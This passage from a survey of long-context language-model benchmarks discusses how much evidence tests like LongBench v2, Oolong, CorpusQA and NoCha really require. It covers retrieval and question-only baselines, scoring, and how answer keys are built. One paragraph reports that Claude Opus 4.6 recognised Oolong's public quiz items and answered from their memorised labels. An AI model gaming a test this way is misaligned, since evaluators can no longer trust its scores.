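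### Why LURCH is not a census

Qin and colleagues selected questions they could annotate, and several of their filters worked against tests with a lot of evidence. The 0.66% figure therefore doesn't represent the share of evidence in a typical long-context test.

LURCH includes only English inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens with naturally occurring text. This excludes all tests at a million tokens and synthetic aggregation tasks, which are the easiest way to make a test that depends on the whole input. LURCH is also a question-answering benchmark, so it has no equivalent of the summarization datasets that make up most of the demanding cell in the 2024 table.

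The evidence check is probably more important. It required a second model to reach the answer three times from the passages the first model had extracted. This is easy when the evidence is two paragraphs, but when it is 60,000 tokens, the first model has to find nearly all of it and the second has to combine it three times without a serious mistake. A sound question can therefore fail the check just because it needs a lot of evidence.

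Qin and colleagues' selection removed all 662 questions they considered from *ETHIC*'s organizing and attributing tasks. Only five, across both tasks, were left after the evidence annotation, and the team dropped those because it required at least five per task. Length explains some of the loss, since the medical inputs average only 29,000 tokens. Strict marking probably explains more. *ETHIC* had stopped requiring an exact match in the organizing task because models almost never got the whole order right.

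But Qin and colleagues also made two choices that raise the measured scope. They left out tasks that mainly ask for a single fact, and they widened each extracted passage to its whole paragraph or table. It isn't possible to say exactly how these effects balance out, but LURCH excludes high-scope tests so thoroughly that it can't show how many exist. It does show that many widely used questions with 100,000-token inputs can be answered from a page or two, once those pages are found.

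### Counts and labels since 2024

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, has the largest set of natural-text questions with labels for required evidence. It labels each of its 25 task types "full" if the task requires evidence from several distant parts of the text, or "partial" if it depends mainly on one area. Fourteen types are full, and every type has 60 questions, so 840 of the 1,500 questions are full, including 140 with inputs of about 256,000 tokens. In an audit of 300 questions, 99.3% had correct labels for language, length, task and required context.

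Some of the 14 types labeled "Full" need most of the text, such as ranking all its words by frequency, sorting a large collection of documents into categories and reporting the proportion in each, or finding every spelling mistake. Others may need only a few passages, such as multi-hop questions over several documents or tracking a commitment through a long conversation. The label mostly indicates that the evidence is spread out, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much of it there is. Still, the benchmark has far more types of demanding task than the 2024 table, where the equivalent cell was almost entirely summarization.

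Labels like these are still unusual. Chen and colleagues compare their benchmark with earlier ones and find none in RULER, ∞Bench, HELMET or LongBench v2. The idea is older than the 2024 survey, though. M4LE, a 2023 benchmark described in the review *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), sorted tasks by where the answer lies, from tasks that rely on a single explicit passage to those that require understanding the whole text. But when Liu and colleagues surveyed context-extension methods in March 2025, they wrote that the tasks in existing benchmarks had no systematic taxonomy, and they compared the datasets by length, size and subject area.

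A few authors now rate their own tests, which makes weak points easier to see. The thesis behind *CRAwLeR* rates its own task high only on dispersion. It interprets the 2024 survey to mean that a real long-context task should be high on at least one of the two dimensions. Under that lenient standard, 66 of the 89 entries in the 2024 table would pass, and almost nothing would count as under-explored.

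*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining gap is the lack of a consistent way to compare models across skills and lengths, rather than a shortage of long-context tasks, because existing benchmarks tend to be either broad but short or long but narrow. This contradicts the 2024 survey less directly than it seems to. The *ATLAS* chart places benchmarks by the number of skills covered and the maximum input length, and a benchmark could do well on both while requiring only small amounts of evidence.

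Huang and colleagues' own selection of tests is more informative. Aggregation is one of the eight skills it covers and accounts for 800 of its 6,438 questions, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The aggregation questions come from the synthetic part of Oolong. Oolong and CorpusQA are two later benchmarks that test aggregation at such lengths. In 2024, no benchmark in the survey's demanding cell did anything similar. Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summarization because they consider the available scoring unreliable. Word-overlap measures are a poor guide to the quality of a long summary, and a model judge's scores depend on the model's version.

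That decision affects how to count the older tests. If nobody can score long summaries reliably, the 15 summarization datasets in the 2024 table do little to test whether a model used all of a long text, and the demanding cell had fewer useful tests than its 18 entries suggest. The newer aggregation tests avoid this problem because their answers are numbers, labels or short lists that a program can check. But they cover a narrower kind of work, since a model could count customer complaints correctly and still summarize them poorly.

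By late 2026, the shortage of benchmarks that require large, scattered evidence is much less widespread than it was. For inputs up to about 250,000 tokens, testers can choose among several benchmarks that use natural text and require a large part of it. Closer to a million tokens, there are few benchmarks, and much of their content is synthetic. The large question-answering collections have changed least. Many of their questions still come from short-text tasks, and lengthening the documents has not increased the amount of evidence needed to answer them.

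## Checking that a test cannot be passed from a small part of the text

Rating tasks by hand is slow, and two careful raters can still disagree. Testers can get separate evidence by removing most of the text and running the test again. If the score hardly changes, the model didn't need the part they removed.

A test with a long input can be easier than it looks. The model may know the answer from its training data or guess it from the options. The evidence may sit near the start or end of the text, or in one passage that a search for the question's own words would find. Five runs with the same model and questions will expose most of these shortcuts:

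1. Ask the question without the text.
2. Give the model only the beginning and end of the text.
3. Give it only a few passages that a search tool picks out. The score is the retrieval baseline.
4. Give it only the passages that an annotator marked as evidence.
5. Give it the full text, and compare this score with the other four.

| What the model gets | Score close to the full-text score | Score far below it |
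| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | The model can guess or remember the answers | The model needs something from the text, perhaps one sentence |
| Beginning and end | The middle is unnecessary | The middle contains some required evidence, perhaps one sentence |
| Retrieved passages | A simple search finds enough evidence | There is too much evidence for a few passages, or the search can't find it |
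| Marked evidence | The rest of the text is unnecessary | The annotator missed something |

The last column is weaker evidence than the middle one, because a model can fail when just one sentence is missing. The comparisons also mean little unless the full-text score is well above the question-only score.

### Guessing and memory

Developers still cite *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) in product announcements. The team recruited 97 students and graduates, who uploaded documents they had read and wrote questions with four options each. The team sent a question back for revision if three small models all got it right, or if a human reviewer could answer it within three minutes using the document's search function. The final test has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. Human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question, and the best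 model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 57.7%.

These questions are hard, but they don't necessarily require a lot of evidence. The question writers were told to avoid simple retrieval, but also to avoid counting large numbers of things, which is one of the clearest kinds of task that does require a lot of evidence.

Random guessing scores 25%. Bai and colleagues also ran five models without the text:

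| Model | Full text | Question only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 33.1% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 25.8% |

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. For GPT-4o, *p* is about 33% with the text and 11% without it. Of its 50 points, about 17 come from lucky guesses, 11 from memory or clues in the question, and 23 from the text. Having the text raises Llama 3.1 8B's score by four points, or about 21 questions. *SWAA* (2025), a paper on processing long inputs with less computation, similarly describes a newer small model's score of 35% as too close to guessing to show whether a method helps.

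Memory helps more with some kinds of document than others. On questions about a single document, GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models saw some of the novels and code in training. On tables and other structured data, GPT-4o scored 18.2% without the text, which is below the guessing rate, probably because it sometimes declined to choose an option. Testers should require a choice, because refusals lower the question-only score and make the text look more useful than it was.

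Some teams use this check to filter questions. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) drop any question that a model answers too well without the text. In their example, a model is asked whose collapse led to the founding of an ancient kingdom that was at war with Minyue in 135 BC, and it answers "Qin dynasty" from memory. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) keeps only the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong without the text, and Qin and colleagues screened LURCH in a similar way. These filters go out of date because a newer model may have been trained on the source or a discussion of it, so researchers have to measure the question-only score again for each model.

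### Keeping only the two ends

When a LongBench v2 text was too long for a model's window, Bai and colleagues cut out the middle. The 108 longest texts each have over 128,000 words, or about 170,000 tokens, so none of them fit in Qwen2.5 72B's 128,000-token window. The model still scored 41.7% on this group without being given any of the texts in full, compared with 34.0% on the texts of medium length. The higher score doesn't mean that longer texts were easier, because the two groups contain different mixes of tasks.

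A drop in score when the middle of a text is removed does not prove that the task needs a long text, because the cut may have removed the few sentences that contain the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shortened the same inputs to a quarter of their length in two ways. One kept only the two ends, and the other kept the relevant content and cut only the rest. On BABILong, which hides short statements about people and objects in passages from old books, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31% when the input was only the ends, which contained the full set of statements in fewer than 1% of cases. When the input kept all the statements and less filler, the score went from 93% to 95%. Someone who ran only the first version might have concluded that BABILong requires a long text, when a handful of sentences is enough.

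The same caution applies to *LooGLE v2* (2025), where Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.0% when given 16,000 tokens of each text, with the middle removed, and 24.2% when given 128,000, which restored more of the middle. The paper interprets this to mean that the model uses information from throughout the text. The result does show that the ends of the texts are not enough, but the score could rise just as much if the model needed only a single fact from the middle of each text.

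### A few retrieved passages

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Infinite*, ran the retrieval check on four well-known benchmarks. They gave Llama 3.1 70B either the full text or about 2,048 tokens of passages that a small search model rated closest in meaning to the question. In an interactive version, Llama could write its own queries and search up to ten times, but at each step it saw only the latest passages and what it had written so far. Over ten searches it could see about 20,000 tokens, nearly a third of a 64,000-token input, so the single search is a better test of whether a small part of the text is enough.

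The table averages the task scores they published. For LongBench, the predecessor of LongBench v2, it uses only the inputs over 8,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Full text | Single search | Interactive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens (13 tasks) | 95.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens (13 tasks) | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| LongBench (13 tasks) | 49.1 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
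| LOFT, 128,000 tokens (12 tasks) | 42.0 | 51.3 | 54.1 |

On RULER at 32,000 tokens, a model that used a single search and saw about 6% of the input came within half a point of the benchmark's 85.6% pass mark. On LOFT, which here required the model to name the relevant documents in a large collection, the single search did better than the full text on ten of the 12 tasks and tied on another. *UNREAL* (2026) found the same pattern on LOFT with a newer model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.

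Zhou and colleagues describe retrieval as generally on par with the full text, which overstates how well retrieval did on LongBench. The full text scored higher on ten of the 13 tasks there, and one of the other three is a classification task on which the full-text score was oddly low, at 12%. The LongBench v2 scores are inconclusive. Retrieval with a single search scored exactly the guessing rate, and the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 100 questions, so the gap between 30% and 33% would be three questions.

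A few tasks did resist:

| Task | Full text | Single search | Interactive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten most common words (RULER, 32,000 tokens) | 95.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Counting distinct passages (LongBench) | 32.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Code completion within a file (LongBench) | 50.0 | 18.4 | 22.6 |
| Needle among other needles (RULER, 64,000 tokens) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 98.0 |

This is expected for the first two tasks, which need nearly the whole input. Retrieval scored low on the other two for different reasons. To complete a line of code, a model probably depends most on the lines just above it, and a search by meaning may not return those. The needle task requires only one needle, which a single search often missed but repeated searches nearly always found. A low retrieval baseline can therefore be the result of a poor search.

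RULER's other aggregation task, naming the three most frequent words, could largely be passed from a small part of the text. At 64,000 tokens, a single search scored 88.7%, against 95.3% for the full text. Proving the answer would require reading most of the words, but the top three are so much more frequent than the rest that a sample of 2,048 tokens is usually enough to identify them. To make a ranking or counting task depend on the whole text, testers need to narrow the gap between the right answer and the runner-up, or ask for an exact count.

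Summarization tests have a similar weakness. GovReport is one of the summarization datasets that Goldman and colleagues rated high on both scope and dispersion. On its longer reports, Llama scored 31.8 with the full text and 27.3 with a single search. The score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and a model can evidently get most of its full-text score without reading most of the report.

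Bai and colleagues ran their own retrieval check on LongBench v2 with much larger amounts of text. Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with its full window of 128,000. GPT-4o did best with the most retrieved text, but was still 0.6 points below its full-text score. Bai and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't solve the questions. That is true in that no model scored very high, but the scores with retrieval were so close to the full-text scores that they don't show the questions need the whole text. The search queries also included the four answer options, so the search tool had the wording of the correct answer.

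### What a strong retrieval baseline does not show

These results leave open whether models can make use of a long text. If a model scores 80% both from five passages and from the whole text, it may have read the whole text well but had nothing to gain from the rest on that test. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the existing benchmarks don't justify the cost of long-context models.

A model that scores below the retrieval baseline on the full text had the same passages in both runs but did worse when more text surrounded them. This suggests that the model has trouble finding or focusing on a small amount of evidence, but it doesn't directly show how well the model can combine a large amount.

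Results on the same test can also vary by model. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, compared how nine models did when given every page and when given only the three pages that a search ranked highest. Five models did worse with every page, by 3.4 to 13.3 points, and GPT-5.5 did about equally well either way. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with every page, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. Three pages were nearly enough to answer these questions for every model, and only the newest models gained from the rest.

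Testers can avoid some of the ambiguity by measuring how much of the marked evidence the search returned, as well as the final score. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on online discussion threads, the best of four search tools found at least 75% of the marked evidence for only 8.8% of the questions. This better supports the claim that a few passages are not enough, although it depends on how generously the annotators marked the evidence.

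### Evidence that is small but hard to find

In ordinary needle tests, the needle is easy to find because it shares words with the question. *NOLIMA* (2025) removes most of that overlap. For example, the needle might be a sentence about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden while it searches a long text that never mentions the city.

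Removing matching words from the question makes the test much harder. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. Models did much better at the same lengths when the words were put back. Small models still struggle with the test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering task.

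The required evidence is still one sentence, though, so the change raises dispersion only in the 2024 sense and does not change scope. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test on recent novels, notes more generally that the length and complexity of the needle limit how much evidence a needle test can require.

A search that matches words would probably do badly on these questions, so a tester who ran only the retrieval check might wrongly conclude that the questions need a lot of text. Giving the model only the marked evidence would show that they need little. GPT-4o scores nearly perfectly on short texts, so it can answer the questions when there is little to search through.

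*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reduces this comparison to one number. It measures how much a model gains from having the marked evidence rather than no evidence, then calculates the share of that gain the model keeps when given a different input. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 14B kept 91% of the gain with the full text and 64% with retrieved passages. On a set of artificial tasks, it kept only 58% with the full text and much more with short selections of evidence. A share near 100% means that the extra text did little harm, but the task may still have been easy. The measure isn't useful for a task that needs the whole input, because the marked evidence and the full text are then the same.

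### Separating long-text ability from short-text ability

A high score on a long test may also just show that the model is good at the task in general. To separate the two, 100-LongBench takes an article that contains the answer and adds other articles until the input reaches a chosen length. Yang and colleagues define a model's base ability as its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Their metric, LongScore, is the relative change from there. With *S* as the score at a longer length and *B* as the base ability:

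LongScore = (*S* − *B*) / *B*

Qwen2.5 14B scores 59.1 on short texts, which is its base ability, and averages 40.7 over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its LongScore is (40.7 − 59.1)/59.1, or −31.1%, a loss of almost a third.

| Model | Base ability | Average on long inputs (rank) | LongScore (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.7 (1) | −31.1% (4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 39.8 (2) | −30.6% (3) |
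| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 (3) | −17.4% (1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 (4) | −28.8% (2) |

Qwen2.5 14B drops from first place to last, and Llama 3.1 8B rises from third to first. The ordinary averages rank the models in the same order as their base abilities, so they are a poor measure of how well each model handles length. The change in ranking is plausible because the developers built Llama 3.1 for 128,000 tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues had to extend the Qwen models' context from 32,000.

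LongScore is useful for comparing ways of extending a model's window, but it is a poor guide for choosing a model. Llama 3.2 1B ranks second on LongScore, although its long-input score is half that of Qwen2.5 14B. Yang and colleagues warn that the metric becomes unstable when base ability is low. It would also be misleading on a multiple-choice test like LongBench v2, where the guessing rate is 25%. A model that falls from 30% to 25% loses only 17% of its score, while one that falls from 80% to 25% loses 69%, even though both end up at the guessing rate. Subtracting the guessing rate from the starting and final scores before calculating the loss would fix this.

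Most 100-LongBench tasks also keep the required evidence the same and add text around it, so LongScore mainly measures how much the extra text lowers a model's score. Counting the distinct passages in the input is an exception, because the evidence grows with the input. At 64,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B lost 1% of its short-text score on finding the right passage and 84% on counting passages.

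## Building and choosing tests that need large, scattered evidence

A model that reads only a few excerpts can't pass a task such as counting distinct passages. Long, realistic tasks of this kind are rare, mainly because somebody has to know the right answer. If a question depends on 2,000 pages, the person writing the answer key has to read them all without making a mistake.

People are not good at answering questions that need large, scattered evidence. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a human expert 12 questions at each of four input lengths, with 90 minutes for each question. At 128,000 tokens, the expert answered 75% correctly and took 18 minutes on average. At a million tokens, the expert answered half correctly and ran out of time or gave up on a third. At 4 and 10 million tokens, the expert finished none. These percentages are rough because they come from one person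 and 48 questions, but a test builder clearly can't get a reliable answer key just by paying people to read.

The difficulty of scoring long summaries adds to the problem, and so does cost. Writing the questions about novels for *One Thousand and One Pairs* cost $3,330, and putting them to commercial models cost about $8,000.

Test builders have found three ways to get answers they can trust. They can join many short texts that already have labels, compute the answers from a table that holds the same facts as the documents, or ask people who have already read the whole text for other reasons. *ETHIC* instead saved effort by having a model prepare most of its answer key.

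### Joining short labeled texts: Oolong

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in two parts. The synthetic part, Oolong-synth, uses ten public datasets of short texts, such as phone messages labeled as spam or not spam, film reviews labeled positive or negative, and quiz questions labeled by the type of answer they call for. Because every item already has a label, a program can compute the correct totals by addition. The tested model sees the items without the labels.

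One mislabeled item could make the answers to many questions wrong, so the team dropped any item that two mid-strength models both got wrong. This removed less than 1% of each dataset. Some of the dropped items were mislabeled, and others were unusually hard.

To make an input, a program fills 95% of the target length with items and gives each one a date and a user number. It picks the mix of labels at random, so a model can't assume that half of the film reviews are positive. Each input then serves for 25 questions of three types:

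- Counting: how many items have a certain label, or which label is the most common.
- User: the same questions about particular users, or which user has the most items with a certain label.
- Timeline: whether a label became more common after a certain date, or in how many months one label outnumbered another.

The input lengths double from 1,000 tokens up to 4 million, with 400 test questions at each length. The number of items that fit in an input depends on the dataset. An input of 128,000 tokens holds more than 3,000 quiz questions but just over 300 film reviews.

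Labels, dates, users and comparisons have to match the answer key exactly. Numerical answers get partial credit. If the right number is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, then:

score = 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|

An answer that is off by one scores 75%, off by two 56%, and off by ten 6%.

Chance performance on Oolong-synth is harder to define than on a multiple-choice test, because the number of possible answers varies. The random baseline picks at random from the valid options, or from the dates or users that appear in the text. For a count, it guesses the number of items divided by the number of labels. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, generated a new set of Oolong-synth questions, on which this baseline scored 23% at 10,000 tokens and 16% at 320,000.

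Exact counts are very sensitive to small error rates. Suppose an input contains 1,000 phone messages, 300 of them spam, and a model classifies 98% of each kind correctly. It misses 6 of the spam messages and wrongly counts 14 of the other 700, so it reports 308. The count is off by 8, so its score is 0.75 to the power of 8, or 10%. With 100 messages and the same error rate, the count would typically be off by about one, for a score of around 75%. The model is no worse at recognizing spam in the longer input, but it has ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Skipping a spam message or counting it twice also throws the count off by one, just as misclassifying a message does.

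A question about whether spam is less common than other messages would still be easy, because 308 is so far below 692 that a small sample would be enough to answer it, as with RULER's three most frequent words. A tester who wants to know whether a model used the whole input should therefore look at the numerical questions separately.

The other part of the benchmark, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast plays Dungeons & Dragons. An episode lasts four or five hours, and its transcript averages 55,000 tokens. Fans had recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode, and Bertsch and colleagues used those records as the answer key. Models have to answer, for example, how many times a character rolled the dice, or what the last spell in each episode was. Searching for the word "roll" isn't enough, because the players speak without a script, go off on tangents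 and sometimes revise an event after it has happened. Inputs range from one episode to 24, or about 1.3 million tokens.

| Model | Synth, 8K | Synth, 32K | Synth, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 118K | Real, 175K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 47.9 |

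All three models scored under 50% on the synthetic part at 128,000 tokens. The claim in the paper's abstract that this holds for both parts is slightly too strong, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.8% on real transcripts of 118,000 tokens.

Some of the decline came from missing answers, which have little to do with how well a model reads. On the synthetic part, Gemini often reasoned for so long that it hit its output limit, and Google's service then returned nothing, which scored zero. A filter against reciting training data blocked other answers. Neither problem occurred on the transcripts, where Gemini was the best model. DeepSeek R1 scored 13% on the synthetic part, below the random baseline, and 60% of its attempts contained no answer. It tended to start writing out a label for every item and run out of space. Testers should report how many answers were cut off, because a larger output limit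 might fix those failures.

Bertsch and colleagues also ran a version with the labels printed next to the items. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger on longer inputs. Judging individual items was therefore not the main difficulty. In the spam example, most errors probably come from losing track of messages, and relatively few from mistaking spam for something else.

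Newer models still decline with length. Sandlund gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the full text at six lengths, on both Oolong-synth and RULER:

| Test | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| Oolong-synth | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |

The same model looks unaffected by length on one test and loses a third of its score on the other. With only 30 Oolong questions at each length, any one of these scores could easily be nine points off, but the overall trend is fairly clear. GPT-5.4 may be better than GPT-5, which had already fallen to 46% at 128,000 tokens, though the two models answered different questions. Because GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra, these results can't show how much of the problem remains in the newest models.

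In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) found a steeper decline for Claude Opus 4.6 on the quiz questions alone. Its score dropped sharply beyond 65,000 tokens and was below 20% on the longest inputs, which went up to a million tokens. They had an interest in a low baseline because they had built an agent to do better than the unaided model.

Their more worrying finding is that Opus sometimes recognized the data. In one run, working inside a coding agent, it reported that it had matched all 3,182 quiz questions to their published labels, and it gave an exact count based on those labels. Ehrlich and Blackman threw out such cases when they could see the model's reasoning, but they couldn't see it in the unaided runs. They recommend generating new tests on the fly. Rearranging public items is not enough, because a model that has memorized the labels can use them in any order.

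Oolong scores reported as a single number are hard to compare across papers. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 59.2% for a model that reads the full text, across 13 lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, but seven of those lengths are 64,000 tokens or less. *TrajLong* (2026) reports 78.2% for Google's lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 55.3% in the original study. Different input lengths or output limits could produce this gap. Agents that split the text among several model calls generally score higher than models that read it all in one call.

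### Computing answers from tables: CorpusQA and SciTrek

A financial analyst might want to know how many companies got more cash from financing than from their operations last year. Someone with a table of the figures can answer in seconds, but someone with only the annual reports has to go through all of them. Lu and colleagues, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, used this difference to build CorpusQA in six steps:

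1. Collect long documents about companies, universities and real estate. Keep those with at least 10,240 tokens and plenty of tables and figures.
2. Have three models extract facts such as revenue from each document, several times over. Keep a value only if a clear majority of the results agree, and discard the document if any value has no majority.
3. Write question templates by hand, and have a model vary the wording.
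4. Combine the extracted values into one table.
5. Have a model translate each question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and run the query on the table to get the answer.
6. Give the tested model the question and the original documents, but not the table.

The answer key seems to be good. People checked 1,000 extractions in each of the two areas that relied on models, and agreed with 94% and 99% of them. When other people reviewed the disagreements, they sided with the models every time. The other two areas used data that was already structured. But the check covered only the extraction. A badly translated query in step 5 would still produce a wrong answer, so the claim that every answer is 100% accurate is too strong.

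CorpusQA has 1,316 questions, split evenly across four nominal lengths. The inputs average 92,500 tokens in the 128K set, 905,000 in the 1M set, 3.7 million in the 4M set and 7.8 million in the 10M set.

| Model and method | 128K | 1M | 4M | 10M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, full text | 82.0 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full text | 80.2 | 50.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full text | 77.8 | 37.3 | – | – |
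| MiniMax-M1, full text | 71.0 | 11.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory system | 67.6 | 45.0 | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search tool | 55.9 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 scored 82% here and 46% on Oolong-synth at the same nominal length, probably in large part because this test has fewer items to combine. Every document has at least 10,240 tokens, so an average input in the 128K set contains at most nine documents, while an Oolong input of that size contains hundreds or thousands of items. An average input in the 1M set can contain up to 88 documents, so Gemini's drop from 80% to 51% reflects both a longer text and more figures to track.

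The last two rows show systems that don't need a large context window. The memory system reads the documents in chunks, keeps notes of a fixed size, and answers from the notes. Lu and colleagues conclude that memory systems are a more robust alternative to long windows, but at both lengths where Gemini could read the full text, it did better that way than with the memory system. The memory system's advantage is that it still works, though badly, on collections too large for the window.

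The search tool's scores collapsed at the two longest lengths partly because of its settings. At those lengths, it returned fewer passages than there were documents in seven of the eight combinations of subject and length, so it could not have found a figure from each document. Its drop to 17% in the 1M set is better evidence that a few passages are not enough.

The required evidence in CorpusQA is still a small share of the text. Suppose a question needs two figures from each document, and each figure takes 50 tokens with its label. With 88 documents, the evidence totals 8,800 tokens, or about 1% of the input. In the 10M set, it could total up to 77,000 tokens, still about 1%. That is a lot of evidence for a test of this length, but most of each report is irrelevant. The model also doesn't have to rule out the rest of the report, because the figure normally appears in a table where a reader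 would expect it.

For *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, writing the database queries first and having a model turn them into English questions. They kept a question only if translating it back into a query gave the same result. The documents are full scientific articles, and the questions concern their titles, authors and references. Examples include finding the largest number of authors on any article and counting the articles that are cited by others in the collection but don't cite any of them.

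The test set has 2,121 questions at four lengths, and the team could make more without paying annotators. To check the answers, they gave 120 questions to crowdworkers, who used the tables because reading a million tokens of articles was impractical. The computed answer matched the workers' majority answer on 83% of them. Some mismatches came from ambiguous wording, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

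Li and colleagues gave models either the articles or just the tables, which average about 2,000 tokens:

| Model and input | 64K | 128K | 512K | 1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, articles | 61.0 | 46.5 | – | – |
| o4-mini, tables | 95.2 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1, articles | 21.1 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1, tables | 69.3 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| Average number of articles | 4.2 | 5.7 | 22.7 | 46.3 |

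OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model tested, and it got fewer than half of the questions right with an average of six articles. It scored much higher with the tables, which suggests that it could usually do the calculation but had trouble extracting the facts from the articles. The models did worst on questions about references and citations. Even with six articles, a question about references may require counting several hundred entries.

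The tables also show that some of the decline would happen without any long text. On inputs of only a few pages, o4-mini loses 23 points as the number of articles rises from four to 46, and GPT-4.1, which answered without writing out any reasoning, loses 53. The answers also get longer, from an average of six words to 64, and the model gets credit only if the whole answer is right. At 128,000 tokens, the length of the correct answer made no significant difference to accuracy, but that doesn't rule out an effect at a million.

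All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The team also did not run Gemini 2.5 Pro at the two longest lengths because it would have cost too much. Such costs help explain why results at a million tokens are scarce even when the questions exist.

### Asking people who have read the book: NoCha

Databases can't supply answers about a character's motives. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, the paper behind the 2024 benchmark NoCha, 23 people wrote claims about novels they had already read. They could write six to ten pairs of claims an hour because they didn't have to read anything new. The benchmark covers 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. The books average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000.

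Each pair in NoCha has a true claim and a false one about the same event in a book. In an example on the project page, from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character with expert skills can't work out which portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. The "key" eventually turns out to be a cure for a poison. The model is given the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

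Pairs are useful because models tend to prefer one answer. When GPT-4o saw only five retrieved excerpts from each book, it correctly rejected 90% of the false claims but accepted only 34% of the true ones, apparently because it said "false" whenever it couldn't find support. It judged 62% of individual claims correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but got both claims right in only 28% of the pairs.

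With the full text, GPT-4o was the best of the original models at 55.8%, and no open model beat random guessing. Readers who had not written the claims agreed with the answer key on 97% of a sample. Pairs don't prevent every lucky answer, though. Team members checked GPT-4o's explanations for its correct judgments and found errors in 22% of them.

Some NoCha pairs need little evidence. Annotators judged that 48% of a sample of 121 pairs required reasoning over the whole book, while 40% needed one longer passage and 12% only a sentence or two. Closed models scored 42% on the whole-book pairs and 60% on those that needed only a sentence or two. Having the full text helped GPT-4o, but by less than the task's description suggests. On pairs that all the closed models had attempted, it scored 58% with the full book and 51% with 50 excerpts from a search tool. The excerpts made up 17% of the book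 on average.

Copyright and the age of the books limit this approach. The team kept most of the dataset private to protect the books and the test, and Gemini refused to process about half of the cases. Books from 2023 and 2024 are no longer new, so the latest models need the question-only check first. *SagaScale* (2026) continues this approach with full-length novels in English and Chinese.

The latest models have been tested on a more practical kind of reading. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, made by Wisedocs, a model has to combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as people do when they review insurance claims. The task is far from saturated. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. But a model could fail because of poor medical judgment as well as poor reading, so the scores are weak evidence about long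 context specifically.

### Bookkeeping or understanding

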